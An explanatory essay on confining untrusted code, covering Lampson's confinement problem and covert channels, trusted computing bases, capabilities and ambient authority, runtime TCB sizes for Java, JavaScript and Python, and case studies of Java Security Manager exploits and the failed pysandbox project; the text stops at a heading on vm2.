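# Confining untrusted code with less trusted code: large language runtimes, small runtimes and capability kernels

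## What it takes to confine a program

A sandbox is any arrangement that limits what a running program can read, change or contact. People need one whenever they run code they did not write and have not checked, such as a script on a web page, a plug-in for an editor or a program produced by an AI model. Some sandboxes rely on the operating system and the processor, while others rely on the software that runs programs in a particular language, such as the Java virtual machine or the JavaScript engine in a web browser.

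Suppose a person downloads a JavaScript program that calculates income tax, and a desktop application, the host program, loads a JavaScript engine to run it. The tax program has to read one file, the year's bank statement, and return one answer, the tax due. It doesn't need the user's other files or the network, and none of its effects should last after it finishes. At least five layers have to work for the tax program to do its job and nothing else.

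| Layer | Its job in the example | What a bug could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Block access to memory outside a program's own allotment, and reserve some instructions for the kernel | Reading the memory of other programs |
| Kernel, the lowest layer of the operating system | Set those memory limits, and check each request to open a file or a connection | Access to any file or device on the machine |
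| Language runtime, here the JavaScript engine | Execute the program strictly by the rules of the language | Access to the host program's memory, and to everything the kernel lets the host do |
| Libraries | Supply dates, text and arithmetic without also supplying files or a network connection | Access to ungranted files through an ordinary function call |
| Host program | Open the right file, pass on that file alone, and accept a number back | Exposure of the wrong file, or an answer that the host treats as a command |

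### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. In the example, the user is the customer, the tax program is the service and its author is the owner. Lampson assumed that designers already knew how to keep a service away from data the customer had not granted, but two dangers remained. The service might not perform as advertised, for example by getting the tax wrong. The only general technical remedy is to certify the program, though the customer can at least show the vendor the wrong answer. The service might also leak the bank statement to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Confinement is the guarantee that a program can pass information out only through channels its user has authorised. It does not guarantee that every program will still work,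 since one that tries to escape may stop.

Lampson listed seven ways to leak, numbered from zero:

- **0.** The service remembers the data, and its owner collects it by calling the service later.
- **1.** The service writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- **2.** The service creates a temporary file and gives its owner access, and the owner reads it before the file disappears.
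- **3.** The service sends a message to a process (a running program with its own memory) that its owner controls.
- **4.** The service encodes the data in its bill, which the owner has to see.
- **5.** The service signals through file locks.
- **6.** The service varies how heavily it loads the machine, and the owner's program watches the effect on performance.

The file-lock leak works because many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another has it open for reading. A service that only has permission to read can therefore set a bit by holding a file open, and another program can test the bit by trying to open the same file. Lampson used three such files. One carries the bit, and the other two act as clocks, so that the sender can announce a new bit and the receiver can acknowledge it. The service can send a message of any length this way without writing anything. The load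 leak is noisier, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the load has some effect on performance, however small.

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for means not intended to carry information at all, such as system load. He classified the locks as storage and the bill as a legitimate channel. In the security standard known as the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense (1985) defined covert channels more broadly and divided them into storage and timing channels. The broader usage is more convenient. It covers any way of leaking information through something not meant for communication, which includes both locks and load.

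Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. This would work, but it is impractical because it also forbids calls to the supervisor (roughly, the kernel). Even harmless-looking requests to the supervisor can leak information. He replaced total isolation with a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. A program can also leak information through its bill and its effect on system load. Lampson proposed that the customer specify both in advance and that the supervisor make the program match, by slowing it down or adding spurious disk accesses. The overhead may be high, and a customer willing to tolerate some leakage can limit its rate instead. Lampson thought it possible to write a trustworthy supervisor,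 but conceded that nobody is likely to find a rigorous way of identifying every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

The Orange Book classed leakage above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed. It described channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and called for systems to be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds. These thresholds protect long secrets better than short ones. At one bit per second, a ten-kilobyte bank statement takes about 22 hours to leak, while a 128-bit encryption key takes about two minutes.

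### The trusted computing base

The supervisor in Lampson's argument is part of the system's trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software in which a bug could break the security policy, the rules about who may do what. Anything outside the TCB can misbehave in any way without breaking the policy. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), written at the US research contractor MITRE, defined the TCB as all of an operating system's access-control mechanisms. The Orange Book, first published in August 1983 and revised in December 1985, broadened this to "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system".

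Where the TCB ends depends on the policy. The Department of Defense noted that some policies concern objects that have meaning only within an application, and that the TCB then includes application software. In the tax example, if the host program and the tax program run in one process, the kernel can only apply the same permissions to both. Only the engine, the libraries and the host can then enforce the rule "this program may read this file and no other", so all three belong to the TCB. The Department also warned that the more code a TCB contains, the harder it is to gain confidence in it.

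"Trusted" is not a compliment in this vocabulary. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the policy, while a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. The JavaScript engine becomes trusted as soon as the user relies on it to hold the tax program, whether or not anybody has ever read its source code. (Lampson used the word a little differently, for a supervisor that the customer *believes* will not leak.)

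Nibaldi set three requirements for a trustworthy TCB: it must check every access, it must protect itself from interference, and its builders must be able to demonstrate convincingly that it is correct. Hardware memory protection is an example of checking every access. For each region of memory a process may use, the processor holds a record of where the region starts, how long it is, and whether the process may read or write it. The processor checks every memory reference against that record and aborts any that violate it, so the software only has to set up the records correctly.

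Correct code is still not enough for confinement. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of TCB software working properly. The file lock in Lampson's list is an example, since it works as its designers intended.

### How a language can act as a sandbox

A language runtime is the software a program needs while it runs. Runtimes differ in size by orders of magnitude. The JavaScript engine in the example includes an interpreter, which carries out the program step by step, and usually a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns heavily used parts of the program into machine code as it runs. It also includes a garbage collector, which reclaims memory the program can no longer use, and built-in libraries, which in many runtimes provide access to files and networks. Parts of these libraries are often native code, compiled from languages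 such as C or C++, and the checks that the runtime applies to ordinary programs don't cover them.

Memory safety lets such software confine an untrusted program. Habitat Chronicles' introductory essay *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) contrasts C++ with Java and Smalltalk. A C++ program can convert any integer into a pointer and so reach any address. Java and Smalltalk have no such conversion, so a program can use an object only if it holds a reference to it. A memory-safe runtime also checks that array indexes stay within the array, and it does not reuse an object's memory while the program still has a reference to that object. The tax program therefore starts with a few references and can get more only by creating objects or receiving references from objects it can already use. It has no way to refer to the host's saved passwords, even if they are in the same process.

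Lampson had already relied on a language in this way. To close leak 0, he observed that an ALGOL procedure has no memory between calls if it refers to no global variables and has no "own" variables, which keep their values from one call to the next. The compiler has to uphold that guarantee, so it is part of the TCB.

A sandbox of this kind can fail in two ways. The program may break out of the language's rules, or the rules may let it reach too much. As an example of the first, suppose the JIT compiler omits a bounds check because it wrongly treats an array index as always in range. The tax program can then read and write past the end of the array, and perhaps go on to reach the whole memory of the process. The second can happen even in a flawless runtime, if its library includes a function that opens any file by name and so exposes all the user's documents to the tax program. Either failure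 is enough to leak the bank statement, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Capabilities and ambient authority

What a program can reach depends on how it gets access. *The Structure of Authority (2005)* illustrates the alternatives with two Unix commands, `cp` and `cat`, which can both copy a file.

A user who types `cp input.txt output.txt` gives the command two names. `cp` has to ask the kernel to open the files, and the kernel checks whether the *user* may open them, so the command runs with the right to open every file the user can. With `cat < input.txt > output.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets the user's commands) opens both files itself. xv6-guide's *I/O and File descriptors*, on a small teaching operating system, describes the steps for the input file: the shell copies itself, opens the file in the copy, and then replaces the copy's code with that of `cat` while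 the file stays open. `cat` receives file descriptors, the numbers by which a process refers to its open files, so it can do its work without the right to open anything.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use. The descriptors given to `cat` are close to capabilities. The names given to `cp` only identify files, and the permission to use them comes from ambient authority, which is access that a program has merely by running. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Its example is the Unix call `open()`, which succeeds or fails without the caller presenting any credentials.

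On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` has the same ambient authority as `cp`, though it doesn't need it here. A malicious replacement for `cat` could open the user's other files. So giving a program the right capabilities does not confine it unless someone also removes its ambient authority. Miller and colleagues add that file descriptors are not quite capabilities, because processes pass them to one another through sockets controlled by an access list.

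Ambient authority is also a problem for programs that aren't malicious. Habitat Chronicles retells a story from Norm Hardy, whose employer sold time on shared computers. The company's FORTRAN compiler had permission to write to the billing file. A customer named that file as the destination for a compiled program, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler could not specify that one permission was for billing and another was for the customer's output. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. The host program in the tax example would run the same risk if it let the tax program choose the name of the file in which to save the answer.

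In a memory-safe language, object references can serve as capabilities if objects can also keep their references private. An object can pass a capability only to an object it can already reach. Miller and colleagues conclude from this that one can establish that authority is confined by checking that a group of objects has no connection to anything outside it. If the tax program receives only a read-only reference to the bank statement and a means of returning one number, it can reach nothing else, as long as the runtime enforces the language's rules and no library supplies another reference.

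### Two places for the boundary

In the example as described, the runtime is the boundary. The tax program and the host share a process, and only the engine and its libraries prevent the program from doing whatever the host can do. All five layers in the table belong to the TCB. This arrangement lets the host share individual objects with the program and call it without switching processes.

The alternative is to place the runtime inside a compartment, which is a process or similar unit whose boundary is enforced by something outside the code, normally the kernel and the processor's memory protection. The compartment contains the engine, its libraries and the tax program, and it has read access to one file, the bank statement, and a channel for one answer. If the tax program exploits the JIT compiler and takes over the engine completely, it gains only access to the bank statement and the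 answer channel, which it was already entitled to. The engine is therefore no longer in the TCB for this policy. The TCB still includes the processor, the kernel, and the code that sets up the compartment and receives the answer.

An ordinary Unix process starts with its user's ambient authority, which the host has to remove before running an untrusted program. On a capability kernel such as EROS, a process has only the capabilities it has been given. In either system, programs that share a processor or a disk can still communicate through covert channels.

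Designers can also combine a language runtime with a kernel, and the TCB then depends on the policy. If two people's tax programs share one runtime in one compartment, the kernel keeps both programs away from the rest of the machine, but only the runtime keeps each program from reading the other person's bank statement.

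## Which parts of a language runtime must be trusted

Appel and Wang (2002), in *JVM TCB*, split the trusted computing base (TCB) of a Java virtual machine (JVM) by the two ways a language sandbox can fail. The safety TCB is the runtime code in which a bug could break type safety, the guarantee that a program uses each value only in the ways its type allows. Such a bug could expose the memory of the whole process. The capability TCB is the library code that decides which files, networks and other resources a program gets. A bug there can give a program a resource it shouldn't have, but not arbitrary access to memory.

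We can tell whether a component belongs to either by assuming it contains the worst possible bug and asking what the tax program could then do that it couldn't do before.

### Component by component

Java programs are usually distributed as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine that the runtime interprets or compiles. An attacker can write bytecode by hand, so the JVM's bytecode verifier type-checks each program before it runs and rejects any that, for example, uses an integer as a reference. A bug in the verifier could let such a program through, so the verifier is in the safety TCB. The compiler from Java source to bytecode is not, because the verifier checks its output. In Sun's Java system around 2001, this meant trusting about 5,000 lines of verifier instead of 31,000 lines of compiler.

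JavaScript engines receive source text and generate the bytecode themselves. *When Flaws Cascade* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists six main components of an engine, none of which is a verifier: parser, bytecode generator, interpreter, runtime, garbage collector and JIT compiler. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small engine whose interpreter and JIT compiler both assume that every bytecode operand is in range and that the stack never underflows, and nothing rechecks this at run time. In such an engine, a bug in the parser or the bytecode generator can corrupt memory, so both belong to the safety TCB.

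The JIT compiler must be trusted because the processor runs the machine code it produces with all the permissions of the process and no type checks except those the compiler inserted. JavaScript compilers also speculate about types. If an addition has only had small integers as operands, the compiler emits an integer addition preceded by guards, which are short tests that return execution to the interpreter when an operand has another type. To make the code faster, the compiler then removes guards and bounds checks that it calculates to be redundant, and a mistake in that calculation can break type safety.

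Ma and colleagues trace one such mistake, CVE-2020-9802, through the compiler. An optimisation meant to avoid computing the same expression twice produced a wrong number. The compiler used that number to derive a wrong range of possible values for an array index, and so deleted a bounds check that the program needed. Of the 43 exploitable bugs that Ma and colleagues followed through several stages of an engine, 30 became dangerous because an optimiser removed a safety mechanism in this way.

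The garbage collector is in the safety TCB because it determines when memory is free for reuse. If it misses a reference, it can reclaim an object that the program can still use. The program's reference then points to memory that may hold something else, perhaps an array whose length field the attacker can overwrite. The collector also depends on the compiler to insert write barriers, which are small pieces of code that notify the collector when the program stores a reference. Ma and colleagues found cases in which the optimiser removed a necessary barrier and the collector freed a live object. Garbage collection errors caused about 24% of the vulnerabilities they studied in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, the highest share among the four engines.

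The core runtime is the code a program needs even when it uses no libraries, such as the code that allocates objects, represents values and handles calls. A mistake in it as small as a missing test could defeat the type system. In Ebner's engine, for example, every value takes up 64 bits. A floating-point number is stored as it is, while other types carry a tag in their top 16 bits, and one tag marks the remaining bits as a pointer. Some bit patterns for NaN, the floating-point result meaning "not a number", begin with the same bits as a tag. If arithmetic could produce one of these patterns, the engine might treat a number as a pointer to an address chosen by an attacker. The engine therefore tests every floating-point result and replaces any that falls in the range of the tags.

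Native libraries belong to the TCB whatever their purpose. A text-formatting routine in C doesn't need to access files, but if it overflows a buffer, the attacker may gain the same access to memory as from a JIT bug. The runtime can't check that the library behaves correctly, so it has to trust it. *Vx* (Kumar, 2026) makes this trust explicit in a young research language that treats each foreign function (one written in another language) as an unchecked promise. A compiler flag lists the promises a program relies on. The list matters because a file can declare the C function `system`, which runs shell commands, to be safe, and ordinary code can then call it with nothing at the call to mark it as dangerous.

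Libraries written in the safe language are easier to judge. For example, a bug in a Java function that opens files in one permitted folder cannot corrupt memory. But if the function mishandles a path containing `..`, the tax program can open files outside that folder, so the function is in the capability TCB. An auditor can rely on the function's source code to judge what it does, because type safety stops the tax program from altering its private variables. Appel and Wang point out that an auditor could not do this in a C or C++ system.

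A harmless library, such as one that sorts lists, is outside the TCB. Even if an attacker rewrote the whole sorting function, the new code would hold only the references its caller passed in, and the runtime would apply the same rules to it as to any other code. The attacker would gain nothing, because the tax program could have contained that code itself. At worst, the program would compute the wrong tax. A type-safe system can therefore have very large libraries and a fairly small TCB.

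The argument holds only if the library contains no native code, has no capabilities of its own, and is not relied on by any security-critical code. For example, a function that compares two strings is harmless until the file library uses it to decide whether a path is permitted, because a wrong result can then allow access to the wrong file.

V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, now has an internal boundary meant to keep a single memory error from exposing the whole process. According to *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025), V8 divides its address space into a trusted domain for security-sensitive objects and a "heap sandbox" for most of the objects that JavaScript can reach. Code in the heap sandbox can reach trusted objects only through lookup tables. If the boundary holds, a bug that corrupts the heap no longer gives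 access to the rest of the process, and much of the engine is no longer part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for protecting the rest of the process. The boundary would not protect two people's tax programs from each other if both kept their data in the same heap.

### Appel and Wang's count

Appel and Wang sorted the source code of several Java systems into seven categories and defined two totals:

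Safety TCB = C + GC + CR

Security TCB = C + GC + CR + UL + TL

The Security TCB is roughly the safety TCB and the capability TCB combined. The table gives their line counts, with the totals recomputed from the rows.

| Category | JDK | Kaffe | Hotspot | BulletTrain | Special J | FPCC (design target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC: front-end compiler, outside the TCB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42,000 | 200,000 (rough estimate) |
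| C: JIT compiler, verifier and linker | 38,200 | 43,200 | 204,500 | 116,200 | 25,000 | 2,650 |
| GC: garbage collector | 7,100 | 2,400 | 15,700 | 11,000 | 3,600 (estimate) | 150 |
| CR: core runtime | 8,900 | 7,200 | 8,900 | 7,600 | 6,000 | 800 |
| UL: libraries in unsafe languages | 14,000 | 10,900 | 14,000 | 48,700 | not available | not available |
| TL: safe libraries that grant access, with L: harmless safe libraries | 14,500 | 16,600 | 14,500 | 13,100 | not available | not available |
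| **Safety TCB** | 54,200 | 52,800 | 229,100 | 134,800 | 34,600 | 3,600 |
| **Security TCB** | 82,700 | not available | 257,600 | 196,600 | not available | not available |

JDK is Sun's Java 2 SDK 1.3 with a simple JIT compiler, and Hotspot is the same SDK with an optimising one. Kaffe was an open-source JVM and BulletTrain a commercial one. Special J and FPCC use proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted compiler supplies a proof that its output is safe and a small trusted program checks the proof.

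Several recomputed totals differ from the printed ones. The JDK's Security TCB is printed as 87,200, probably because two digits were swapped. BulletTrain's printed totals (123,800 and 185,600) leave out its garbage collector. Kaffe's printed total of 47,800 omits the 5,000 lines that Appel and Wang say they allowed for a verifier, which Kaffe did not yet have. Their conclusion also gives a JVM with a simple compiler a Safety TCB of about 67,000 lines, which matches no column.

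The Hotspot column does add up to 257,600 lines: 204,500 for the compiler, 15,700 for the garbage collector, 8,900 for the core runtime, 14,000 for native libraries and 14,500 for safe libraries. This total somewhat overstates the amount of trusted code, because Appel and Wang had not yet separated the harmless libraries from those that grant access. The JDK column has the same core runtime and libraries, so Hotspot's faster compiler and more efficient garbage collector account for the whole difference of 174,900 lines.

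The formula for the Safety TCB also omits nearly all of the JVM's libraries, although Appel and Wang's definition includes libraries written in languages such as C. A person who runs Hotspot with its native libraries trusts 243,100 lines not to break type safety. Including native libraries raises the count much more for BulletTrain, from 134,800 lines to 183,500.

Foundational proof-carrying code (FPCC) was a Princeton project to find the smallest possible TCB for running untrusted code. The design target for its Safety TCB was 3,600 lines, about one sixty-fourth of Hotspot's. Some 200,000 lines of compiler, prover and garbage collector would have moved outside the TCB. But the approach does little to reduce the library code that must be trusted. Using BulletTrain as a model, Appel and Wang thought a Security TCB of 65,000 lines plausible, about a quarter of Hotspot's, so most of what an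 FPCC user would have had to trust was library code.

### How large runtimes are now

The 2002 figures are out of date. Current counts can be matched only roughly to the seven categories, because they mostly divide code by language or folder and seldom by whether a bug in it could break a sandbox.

*A visual chronicle of the JDK's journey* (Gross, 2025) gives line counts by module for OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, excluding blank lines and comments. Debian, which distributes Linux software, publishes line counts by language for whole source packages, including tests. Open Hub, a site that analyses open-source projects, has a line count for V8.

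| Runtime | Version or date | Lines of code | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJDK | 24, March 2025 | 4.3 million, of which HotSpot about 950,000 and `java.base` about 650,000 | Source folder without tests (Gross) |
| OpenJDK | 26, March 2026 | 1,348,144 C++; 488,951 C; 5,732,314 Java | Whole package (Debian) |
| V8 | Undated | 1,625,029 C++; 628,889 JavaScript | Whole project (Open Hub) |
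| CPython, the standard Python | 3.14.3, early 2026 | 718,653 C; 758,439 Python | Whole package (Debian) |
| QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine | April 2025 | 65,819 C | Whole package (Debian) |
| Lua, a small scripting language | 5.5.0 | 21,354 C | Whole package (Debian) |

HotSpot is the part of OpenJDK closest to Appel and Wang's Safety TCB. OpenJDK's *The HotSpot Group* lists a class loader, an interpreter, two or three JIT compilers and several garbage collectors among HotSpot's components. The module `java.base` holds the collections, mathematics, time and input/output code that all other modules use, so it mixes harmless libraries with libraries that grant access. Another quarter of the source code is `java.desktop`, which draws windows and buttons.

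CPython's C code includes the interpreter and the native parts of its standard library, and a memory error in either could let an attacker take control of the process. The Python code includes tests and a wide range of libraries. The count for V8 isn't broken down by component, but its JavaScript is probably mostly tests, and some of its C++ must be tests too.

Counts of the same runtime's code vary widely. Open Hub counts 12.6 million lines in OpenJDK, while Debian's figures for version 26 add up to 9.4 million. OpenJDK puts HotSpot at more than 1.2 million lines, about a quarter above the figure implied by Gross's percentages. Ulbrych (2026), in *CPython*, counted 2.9 million lines in all languages, nearly twice Debian's total for CPython. A 20% difference between two runtimes therefore means little unless the same person counted both the same way. V8 and QuickJS both run JavaScript, but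 V8 has about 25 times as much C and C++, a much larger difference than those between counts of the same runtime.

HotSpot grew roughly fourfold between 2001 and 2025, though the counting methods differ too much to give a precise rate. Appel and Wang's figure of 229,100 lines is for the Java of 2001. In *OpenJDK, JDK 8u20, SLOC counts*, shipilev (2014) found 521,039 lines of C++ in the HotSpot folder. By March 2025, HotSpot had roughly 950,000 lines.

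A JIT compiler can be small. Ebner's engine has about 2,500 lines of C for its bytecode compiler, interpreter, runtime and garbage collector, and 1,400 for the JIT compiler on one type of processor. But the engine runs only a subset of JavaScript, without closures or exceptions, and a browser could not use it.

### What line counts miss

Appel and Wang called the number of lines "a very crude measure" because it reveals little about the quality of the code. Quality depends partly on the programming language. *Pre-PEP*, a proposal to introduce Rust into CPython, argues that Rust can eliminate entire classes of bugs and security vulnerabilities. A line count doesn't distinguish Rust from C, tested code from untested code, or old code from new code.

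The age of the code matters because its total size can stay almost constant while the code itself changes. The amount of C++ that Debian counted grew by only 1% between OpenJDK 25.0.2 and 26. But *PUSHES REPORT* (2025), a tally of changes to JDK 25, lists 2,628 changes made by early July 2025, of which 1,281 were to HotSpot, including 519 to its compilers and 184 to its garbage collectors. Anyone who audited HotSpot for one release would have to review a good deal of code again six months later.

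Much of the code may also be out of the attacker's reach. HotSpot has several garbage collectors, but a running JVM normally uses one. Gross found 402,000 lines of assembly language for vector arithmetic in a module that stays off unless the host enables it at start-up. Enabling it lets the tax program exercise much more code, though OpenJDK stays the same size. A small amount of code can be more dangerous if the program can reach it. The class `sun.misc.Unsafe` gives Java code direct access to memory, so a program that can call it doesn't need a bug to break type safety. Its maintainers have deprecated 79 of its 87 methods but have not yet been able to remove the class.

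The width of the interface, meaning the number of functions a program can call and what each accepts, is another separate matter. Java's newer library for calling code outside the JVM has about 11,000 internal lines and only about 1,000 that programs can see. The visible lines are the place to start when checking the capability TCB, because they determine what the tax program can request. The hidden lines also need checking, since they carry out the requests. A narrow interface isn't necessarily safe. One function that runs any shell command is narrower than a library of fifty list operations but far more dangerous.

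None of the counts includes the tools that build the runtime. Even if HotSpot's source contains a correct bounds check, a faulty C++ compiler could remove it. Ebner proves memory safety for the finished executable, which removes the C compiler, assembler and linker from the TCB. The TCB instead includes a formal model of the processor's instructions, the program that checks the proof, and a description of how Linux handles twelve system calls.

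That description matters because a runtime's authors can easily overlook ways it depends on the operating system. Ebner's engine stores pointers in 48 bits and needs all its memory to lie below address 2<sup>47</sup>. On some processors, Linux can hand out higher addresses once the lower range is full, and the engine did not always guard against this until the attempt at a proof revealed the problem. The proof also revealed a missing check that the processor had discarded its stored copy of old instructions. Without this check, the processor might run stale code instead of what the JIT compiler had just written.

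Hardware faults can also break type safety, even if every line of the runtime is correct. Dr. Dobb's describes Govindavajhala and Appel's attack on a JVM, which relies on memory errors and requires the attacker to load a Java program and interfere physically with the machine. A single flipped bit can change where a reference points, so that the program treats an object of one type as an object of another.

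## Whether a larger trusted runtime makes a weaker sandbox

A line count says little about security without some further assumptions. The usual case against large runtimes has four premises:

1. Any trusted line may hold a bug that lets a program escape.
2. Larger programs don't have so many fewer bugs per line that it makes up for their size.
3. The attacker writes the program that the runtime executes, and so can reach much of the runtime.
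4. Nobody has reviewed the whole runtime.

If all four hold, more trusted code means more ways out.

### What each premise contributes

Any line of trusted code may, almost by definition, contain a bug that compromises the sandbox, but most bugs in trusted code do not. For example, a runtime that rounds a number incorrectly will usually just give a wrong answer.

A sandbox exposes more of itself to an attacker than most other software does. An outsider can attack a web server only by sending it requests, but a sandboxed program can call library functions in any order, create and discard objects in any pattern, and repeat a loop until the JIT compiler optimises it.

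In May 1996, four months after the release of Java 1.0, Frantz (1996) pointed out in *Runtime info flow in Java* that holes in the operating system wouldn't matter if the Java runtime could contain applets, the small programs that web pages then carried. The proof that it could was "left as an exercise for the student". Ten years later, Paul and Evans (2006) still thought in *Comparing Java and .NET security* that it was infeasible to make formal claims about the overall security of either Java or .NET, Microsoft's similar platform, because both had such large trusted computing bases.

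A simple formula combines the premises:

Expected ways out = L × d × r × s

L is the number of trusted lines in thousands, and d is the number of exploitable bugs that programmers introduce per thousand lines. The attacker's program can reach a share r of those bugs, and a share s survives review and testing. The figures below are invented for illustration. The last column assumes that bugs occur independently, so the chance of at least one way out is 1 − e<sup>−E</sup>, where E is the expected number of ways out.

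| Runtime | L | d | r | s | Expected ways out | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Large, equal quality | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Large, a tenth of the bugs per line | 1,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| Large, a tenth of the reach | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| Large, a tenth of the bugs survive testing | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50% | 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
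| Large, a tenth of the bugs per line and a tenth survive | 1,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 5% | 0.25 | 22% |

The large runtime has fifty times as many lines as the small one, so at equal quality it has fifty times as many expected ways out of the sandbox. A tenfold advantage in bug density, reach or testing still leaves it with five times as many, but tenfold advantages in two of these leave it with half as many. The size argument can therefore fail, but only if the large runtime is much better in other respects.

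The last column also suggests that modest cuts achieve little, because an attacker needs only one way out. Halving the large runtime of equal quality would reduce the expected number of ways out from 25 to 12.5, but at least one would still be practically certain to exist, although it might take longer to find. A smaller TCB makes a sandbox likely to hold only if it brings that number below about one.

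### Java's Security Manager

Java has the longest record. From its first release, it included a component called the Security Manager, which controlled a program's access to files, networks and other resources. Before opening a file, the library called the Security Manager, which examined the call stack, the chain of functions that had led to the request. If any function in the chain came from code without the necessary permission, the request failed. Library code could also mark an operation as privileged, and the check then ignored the callers further back. A program without permission to read files could therefore still get the local time, even though the library had to read a time-zone file to find it.

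In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits for vulnerabilities with registration numbers from 2003 to 2013. They ran each one, discarded those that didn't work, merged duplicates and reduced the rest to the essential code. Of the 61 that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two only made the system unavailable. The exploits relied on nine weaknesses, and most used several.

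| Weakness | What the attacker gained or used | Exploits, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | Internal library classes that ordinary programs may not use | 32 |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | A way to obtain such internal classes | 31 |
| Definition of privileged classes | The attacker's own code, running with full permissions | 31 |
| Reflection | Access to private functions and variables through Java's facilities for inspecting programs | 28 |
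| Confused deputies | Trusted code that makes a call on the attacker's behalf | 22 |
| Caller-sensitive functions | Functions that behave differently if their immediate caller is trusted | 22 |
| Method handles | A newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Serialisation and type confusion | Objects rebuilt from stored data in an impossible state, or treated as the wrong type | 9 |
| Privileged code execution | Calls that pass every permission check | 7 |

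Some library functions, known as caller-sensitive functions, skipped the permission check if their immediate caller was trusted. The attacker gained nothing by calling such a function directly, so the exploit used a confused deputy, a trusted library class that made the call instead. Holzinger and colleagues calculated that changing or replacing these caller-sensitive functions would have made 22 of the 61 exploits infeasible.

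Only four of the 61 exploits involved type confusion, which is a failure of the safety TCB. The rest relied on library code that enforced access rules badly or exposed too much. Security Explorations (2016), a research company that investigated Java, likewise said at a conference that Java exploits were reliable because they did not involve memory corruption. But 52 of the original 87 exploits came from Security Explorations, so the sample may reflect what its researchers were good at finding, and it probably understates the share of memory errors.

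The Java record supports the size argument in a way that Appel and Wang's categories don't show. They left harmless libraries out of the TCB, but under the Security Manager every class in the standard library had all permissions, so each added class was another that untrusted code might get to use those permissions on its behalf. One exploit used a class from Java's management library, which had nothing to do with most applets, because it had a public function that could load any class. Holzinger and colleagues also found that the number of internal packages Java had to keep away from programs grew from four in Java 1.7.0 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8.

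In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015), Coker, Maass and colleagues examined how open-source Java applications used the Security Manager. They found that developers often misunderstood it and that benign programs didn't use all the flexibility it offered. Exploits did things benign programs didn't, such as switching the Security Manager off while running. Coker and colleagues proposed two rules, one against changing the Security Manager and one against gaining privileges, which stopped a representative set of Java 7 exploits without breaking the benign applications. The rules removed unneeded flexibility from the sandbox without making the runtime smaller.

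Java's maintainers gave up on the Security Manager. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire it, explains that permission checks were feasible in Java 1.0 because the library had only eight packages. As the library grew, the checks spread with it, and permissions began to interact in surprising ways. Some let code perform a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should have required a more powerful permission.

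*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) reports that more than 1,000 methods (functions belonging to a class) had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges to work for restricted callers. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods with the sandbox in mind. JDK 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager, and the maintainers expected to delete over 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

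This is good evidence that access checks scattered through a growing library take a lot of work to maintain. It is weaker evidence about how often the sandbox failed, because the maintainers had other reasons to retire the Security Manager. Browsers had stopped running applets, and the Security Manager was off by default. Few applications enabled it, and most of those granted their code every permission. Mullan and Buckley advise people to confine Java programs the same way as native ones, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system mechanisms outside the runtime. OpenJDK notes that .NET has also dropped support for permission-based access control.

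### Python and pysandbox

The Python programmer Victor Stinner worked for three years on pysandbox, an attempt to confine Python programs inside CPython. pysandbox hid dangerous functions and attributes from untrusted code that ran in the same process as the host. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes how it failed.

Within three months of the first release in June 2010, somebody found a way to alter the table of built-in functions that the sandbox relied on. Stinner blocked it, and a second route to the same table turned up immediately. More vulnerabilities followed seven months later. In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more in less than a day. One let a program read files it couldn't open, because Python's error messages quote source code. The other used Python's debugging information to get from the untrusted code to the host's variables.

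These features all worked as Python's designers intended. Stinner saw the leak through error messages as proof that CPython could not contain a sandbox, because blocking the function that opens files is not enough if unrelated functions can read them too. He also argued that reviewers should have as little code as possible to audit. Pysandbox depended on the whole core of Python, which had more than 126,000 lines of C in two directories alone, and a single bug was enough to escape.

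Stinner's account supports the conclusion better than it supports the emphasis on length, because a CPython half as long with the same debugging features would have failed too. Length matters more for another problem he mentions, the many known ways to crash Python with ordinary types and functions. A reply in the same discussion, *The pysandbox project is broken*, treats any such crash as a probable security hole. It says that CPython lacked a clean way for the host to configure what an embedded interpreter can do, and that hostile code could still crash the runtime. CPython was therefore deficient in both its capability TCB and its safety TCB.

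The attempts to fix pysandbox also made it less useful. By the end, a program could not even delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures, and Stinner judged the sandbox impractical for anything more complex than simple arithmetic. He now recommends putting the entire Python process in an external sandbox, and the pysandbox repository carries a warning to the same effect.

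### vm2

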